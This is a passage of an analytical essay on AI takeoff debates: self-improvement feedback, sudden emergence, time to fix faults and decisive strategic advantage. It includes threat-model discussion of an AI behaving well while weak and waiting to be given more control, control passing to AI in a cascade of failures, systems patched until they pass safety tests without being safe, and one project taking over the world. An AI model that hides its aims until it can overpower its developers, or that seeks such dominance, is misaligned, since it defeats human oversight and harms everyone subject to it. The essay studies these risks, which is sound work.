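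In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, observed that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each combined a standard Transformer with a lot of computing power and beat more specialized programs. Their success strengthens the case that simple, general methods work, but it is weaker evidence for large innovations, because GPT-3 was mostly a much bigger version of GPT-2.

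A later argument about GPT-4 had the same problem. One writer cited Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements and concluded that Hanson was right on this point. A critic replied that most of the difference came from computing power and engineering, and that the Transformer's key insight was very simple. The writer then divided the question, saying that Hanson seemed right that many people in many places would make the improvements, and that Yudkowsky seemed right that the finished system would have an elegant design. Both claims can be true, and we can't infer from either how large the improvements are.

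A list of improvements would be better evidence than any single program. One of Hanson's readers pointed to such a list for the program that beat the human champion at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. Over a year the program gained about 400 points on the Elo scale, a logarithmic measure of playing strength. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. The top two changes therefore supplied about 40% of the gain, so the progress was neither very lumpy nor very granular.

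Hanson also argued that AlphaGo Zero was just one more simple, general tool, like a method for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Computers had long been superhuman at such narrow tasks, he said, and most real problems require complicated combinations of tools. He argued that even the last tool needed for general AI would not put its inventors far ahead. His claim about complicated combinations looks much less plausible now. Language models with fairly simple designs write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and complete freelance projects, although companies add a lot of further training and software around them. But he could still be right about the inventors' lead, since rivals can use simple tools too.

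Yudkowsky has since said that simple systems with more computing power improved even faster than the original foom argument assumed. Because fast gains no longer seem to require self-improvement, Yudkowsky now finds it more plausible that AI could stay impressive but not superintelligent for a while. This position separates fast progress from foom more clearly than the 2017 post did.

### Self-improvement and jumps

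The original case for foom relied mostly on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Yudkowsky concluded that there would be a sharp break with the past, but feedback by itself only supports a claim about speed. Concluding that there would be a jump also requires assuming that AI's ability to improve AI arrives abruptly.

In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good put forward a version of this argument in which an "ultraintelligent" machine designs still better machines and leaves human intelligence far behind. Matthew Barnett argues in reply that by the time anyone builds such a machine, there will already be machines that are nearly as good, so the new one will have only a modest advantage over humans and existing machines combined. That advantage may compound, but economic growth also compounds, usually without jumps.

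This shows that feedback can produce a steep curve without a jump, but not that it will. Someone who expects a threshold would deny that nearly ultraintelligent machines come first, or would say they are of little use.

Sammy Martin, who has tried to untangle the two sides' arguments, identified the missing premise more precisely. When Martin was writing, AI could hardly improve AI at all, while an AI that matched humans at everything relevant could do so very quickly. These facts establish the two ends of the curve but not its path between them. In Bostrom's diagram in *Superintelligence*, growth speeds up sharply at about human level and again when AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself. Martin added a curve on which AI helps a little at first and then more and more. This curve becomes just as steep as Bostrom's but reaches superhuman ability sooner, because AI starts helping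 earlier.

Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the tasks in AI research each year and does them instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research is twice as fast after five years, ten times as fast after nine, and a hundred times as fast about 11 months later. The curve has no break, but nearly all of the acceleration comes in the last year. A real threshold would require AI's help to stay close to zero until the end.

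Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect a hard takeoff. The first was that a chain of self-improvements should either peter out or explode, because a soft takeoff would require a precise balance of diminishing returns, which he called a "keyhole". In the standard model, steady exponential growth requires the returns parameter r to be exactly 1. But a gradual takeoff doesn't, because growth also accelerates slowly when r is slightly above 1. The keyhole argument also leaves out the period when AI does only some of the research.

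Yudkowsky's other reason was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, but only humans have built a technological civilization, which might mean that a small change took our ancestors across a threshold of general intelligence. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Once selection began to favour the abilities that science and technology require, those abilities could have improved quickly but continuously. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make useful systems all along.

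Martin accepts this answer but doesn't think evolution gives much reason to expect continuity either, because developers may take a different route. Hanson also considers the comparison relevant, and said in the interview with AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

METR's findings at Anthropic fit Martin's curve better than a threshold, because AI was already speeding up research there while most of the work still needed close human involvement. A threshold could still come later.

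Faster AI research also doesn't by itself imply better AI in general. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes it as almost the default story that superintelligence in every field will follow soon after AI automates its own research, but argues that such automation isn't sufficient. The story holds only if skill at improving AI, where experiments are relatively quick and results are easy to score, carries over to work where experiments are slower and results are harder to score.

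### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

People who talk about a "hard takeoff" may mean a sudden change before general AI exists or a rapid one afterwards. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) calls the first a "sudden emergence", in which AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until a jump produces extremely capable ones. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* calls this a discontinuity to general AI, as opposed to one from it. Garfinkel calls the second an "explosive aftermath", in which capability rises very quickly once general AI exists.

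General AI could emerge suddenly and then improve slowly, if the breakthrough were hard to build on and each new system took years to train. It could also emerge gradually and then improve explosively, as on Martin's curve. The feedback argument therefore supports only the claim that general AI would improve explosively after it emerges. An argument for sudden emergence needs the additional premise that systems slightly short of general AI are nearly useless.

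Christiano has said that AI safety researchers roughly agree that progress would be very fast by the time AI reached human level, and disagree mainly about what happens before then. *Soft-hard takeoff*, another page on the same wiki, proposes discussing the shape of progress before takeoff separately from the speed of takeoff. Its writer suspects that Christiano and Yudkowsky don't disagree about the speed. If so, much of the debate about "slow" and "fast" takeoff has been about the shape of progress before takeoff.

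The distinction also helps with a worry the philosopher Will MacAskill raised. Older arguments for AI risk described one system improving itself explosively, while some newer ones describe many systems gradually gaining power. MacAskill thought the two had little in common except their conclusion, which might suggest that people had kept the conclusion and looked for new premises. Martin replied that the older arguments were about what would follow human-level AI and the newer ones mostly about what would come before it. People had become less confident in a jump but hadn't abandoned the idea of very fast growth afterwards.

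By late 2026, sudden emergence in its strong form had already failed. AI systems that still fell short of people in many ways were clearly consequential, since they were writing most of Anthropic's code and completing many freelance projects to a professional standard. A jump from present systems to fully general ones is still possible, but it would start from a much higher level than in Garfinkel's hypothesis. Whether the aftermath would be explosive is as open a question as before.

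### Continuity and time to correct mistakes

In Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the slow-takeoff view is that there will be time to test AI slightly below human level and to involve governments. Barnett makes a related argument about safety research, that developers have to get a new AI's values right the first time if it might suddenly become far more capable than everything else. If each system is only slightly better than the last, developers can notice faults, shut down the faulty systems and improve the next ones. Existing AI can also help monitor new AI. A failure would then look less like a sudden takeover and more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's.

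This argument needs a premise about speed. Let g be the gain in log capability from one system to the next, and let v be the monthly growth in log capability. A new system then arrives every g/v months. Continuity suggests that g is small, so lessons from one system are likely to apply to the next. But if developers need T months to find, understand and fix a fault, they can finish before the next system arrives only if g/v is greater than T.

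Suppose that each system is twice as capable as the last and that fixing a fault takes three months. If capability doubles every 4.5 months, developers have six weeks to spare before the next system arrives. If it doubles every two weeks, six more systems arrive before the fix is ready, and the latest is 64 times as capable as the one with the fault. Smaller steps between systems don't help, because halving the step also halves the time until the next system. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* forecasts continuous progress that might leave too little time for fixes.

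Developers could stop and wait for the fix, but a company that pauses for three months needs a lead of at least three months, an agreement with its rivals, or a willingness to fall behind. Whether there is time for corrections therefore depends on how far ahead a developer is, as well as on the speed of takeoff.

Martin suggests that less capable AI could supervise more capable AI even in a very fast takeoff, as long as the takeoff is continuous, because the intermediate systems would still exist. This could work if AI systems also do the checking and repairs, which would make T much shorter. If people have to understand each fault first, the intermediate systems may be replaced too quickly to be of much use.

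Gradual progress also helps developers correct faults only if the faults show up early. One of Barnett's readers argued that an AI too weak to win a conflict with its developers has no reason to start one. It could behave well and wait while it is put in charge of more work. Another reader imagined companies deploying many AI systems that they know to be unreliable, because each earns a lot of money and adds only a little risk. Together the systems might eventually become powerful enough for control to pass to them in a cascade of failures, even if no system was much stronger than the one before. Barnett replied that some systems would probably try and fail before any succeeded, and that developers would learn from those failures. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how AI systems behave and doesn't follow from continuity.

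Even a visible fault may be too hard to fix. A third reader expected that a careful project with a lead of several years would still fail by default. Its systems would keep failing safety tests, and its researchers wouldn't know how to solve the underlying problem. The project would then lose its lead, ignore some of the tests, or keep patching its systems until one passed the tests without being safe.

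### Continuity and dominance

A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to let one party take over the world. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. If it does, and such discontinuities are as rare as that analysis concludes, planning for one party's dominance is less important. This argument depends on an unstated premise that rivals stay close enough to resist if there is no large discontinuity.

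Barnett's counterexample is the rifle, which became a little more accurate each decade, apparently without any surprising leap. Countries rich enough to manufacture rifles still had a large military advantage over those that weren't, and western European nations used their industrial technology to conquer much of the world. Gradual progress in the leading countries didn't help people without access to it.

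In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to estimate how large a lead such an advantage would require. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the arrival of advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. A 30-year lead would correspond to three years at 10 times the pace and less than four months at 100 times.

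Kokotajlo thought an AI project could plausibly keep its secrets for that long. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still made its first bomb four years after the United States. A leading project wouldn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others published and add its own secret discoveries. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

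In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in his argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that everyone's work produces 100 ideas a year, so that a project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead. If the pace rises tenfold, those 300 ideas put the project less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

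Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. The same is true of the projects if each relies on its own secret ideas. But if 90% of the leader's progress comes from ideas that anyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

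A reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better model, but the original argument still fails under it. If dominance requires a lead of 3,000 ideas, or 30 years of progress at the old pace, a project that begins three years ahead has a lead of only 300. It still has to find another 2,700 ideas that its rivals don't get. Kokotajlo concluded that takeover becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread among projects.

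Kokotajlo still thought it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A company might also use its technology to help it gain control of a government through lobbying and activism rather than war. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a smaller organization could. One reader added that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as AI research, which would make secrets more valuable.

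The rifle example shows that continuity doesn't rule out dominance. But given Kokotajlo's correction, a small early lead doesn't make dominance likely unless the leader also has a large share of the research, unusually good secrecy, or a feedback loop its rivals can't match. Public tests suggest that no company had such a lead in late 2026, since the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied. But these tests cover only released models, and a company could be further ahead with models it uses internally.

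A jump in AI capability doesn't guarantee that one project will dominate. If the inventors publish their method, or a rival finds it a month later, everyone's capability may jump at about the same time. Rivals with slightly weaker AI may also be able to fight back, which *Soft-hard takeoff* suggests is Christiano's reason for doubting that one project would dominate.

### Why the claims may still go together

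Claims that don't imply one another can still be correlated. Ryan Greenblatt wanted to keep the properties of takeoff separate but called them "quite correlated". If AI passes very quickly from useful to superhuman, it has little time to affect the economy first. If further progress depends on building more chips and power stations, takeoff will be longer and the economic effects will be larger. Greenblatt doubted that, if takeoff came soon and depended only on better software, the world economy would grow by as much as 25% a year before AI far exceeded human ability.

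A single missing component could make progress lumpy, abrupt and fast at the same time. Martin cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of abilities that AI still lacked: understanding language as people do, building on what it has already learned, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own thinking. Suppose we score each ability from 0 to 1, and a system scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.01 on the fourth. Raising the fourth score to 0.9 makes the system 90 times as useful if its usefulness is the product of the scores, but only about a third more useful if it is their average.

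One of Hanson's readers pointed out that many of the improvements behind the atomic bomb had no effect on the size of the explosion by themselves, but together they took it from nothing to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. The last improvement gets the credit for the whole gain, although any of the others could have come last. A newly completed AI could also benefit immediately from resources that already exist. For example, if it suddenly learned to understand language, it could read every book ever written.

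Much of the dispute is about whether AI is more like the product or the average. In Martin's account, Christiano would expect a system good at three of Russell's abilities and mediocre at the fourth to be fairly capable, while researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, would expect it to be much less capable than a system good at all four. Current systems give some support to the average, because they are already useful in programming and research despite serious weaknesses. But one remaining weakness could still prevent AI from working without people, and fixing it would then matter far more than fixing the others did.

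A fast takeoff can be evidence of a jump if the two might share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is missing one component whose discovery would bring large innovations, a jump and a fast takeoff together. Otherwise, each of the three has an independent 20% chance. The overall chance of a jump is then 36%, and it rises to 64% if we learn that takeoff will be fast. If we also learn that innovations are small, it falls to 20%, because we have ruled out the missing component. People who infer a jump from speed may be reasoning well if they have no other evidence, but they should stop once they know that the speed comes from many small gains.

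Very fast growth can also have the same effect as a jump on people who adapt slowly. Martin notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, yet the industrial revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia. In the two years a government might need to pass a law, an economy that doubles every 23 years grows by 6%, while AI that doubles in capability every three months becomes 256 times as capable.

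The difference between a steep curve and a jump may hardly matter to that government, but it affects what would help. On a steep curve, more frequent measurements and laws that take effect automatically at stated levels of capability would give it more time to respond. A true jump has no intermediate levels to measure, so any preparations have to be in place beforehand.

### The premise behind each inference

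The table lists the inferences with the premise that each one needs and the kind of evidence that would support it.

| Inference | Premise it needs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations are small, so takeoff will be slow | Small gains come rarely and do little to speed up later ones | Counts of improvements that stay low as AI does more research; estimates of r clearly below 1 |
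| Innovations are small, so no project will get far ahead | Rivals soon obtain most improvements, and no project makes a large share of them | Short delays before rivals match secret methods; research spread across many developers |
| An innovation is large, so capability will jump | The gain takes effect quickly and across most of the measure | Dated results from before release, on a measure that forecasters chose in advance |
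| AI improved quickly in one field, so it will do so in general | The field resembles most other valuable work | Similar gains in unrelated fields, including those where results are slow or hard to score |
| AI can improve AI, so capability will jump | AI gives little help until it crosses a threshold | Research that hardly speeds up as AI takes on more tasks, then speeds up abruptly |
| Progress will explode after general AI, so general AI will emerge suddenly | Systems just short of general AI are nearly useless | Little economic or scientific value from systems with one serious weakness |
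| Progress will be continuous, so there will be time to correct failures | Faults show early, and developers can fix them before the next system arrives | Repair times well below the time between systems, even as progress speeds up |
| Progress will be continuous, so nobody will dominate | Leads stay too small to be decisive at the new pace | Comparisons of developers' internal systems that show small gaps |
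| Takeoff will be fast, so there will also be a jump | Both have a common cause, such as a missing component | Experiments in which one added component greatly improves performance on many tasks at once |
| Takeoff will be fast, so people will experience it as a jump | Institutions respond more slowly than capability changes | Response times to earlier AI advances that are several times the doubling time |
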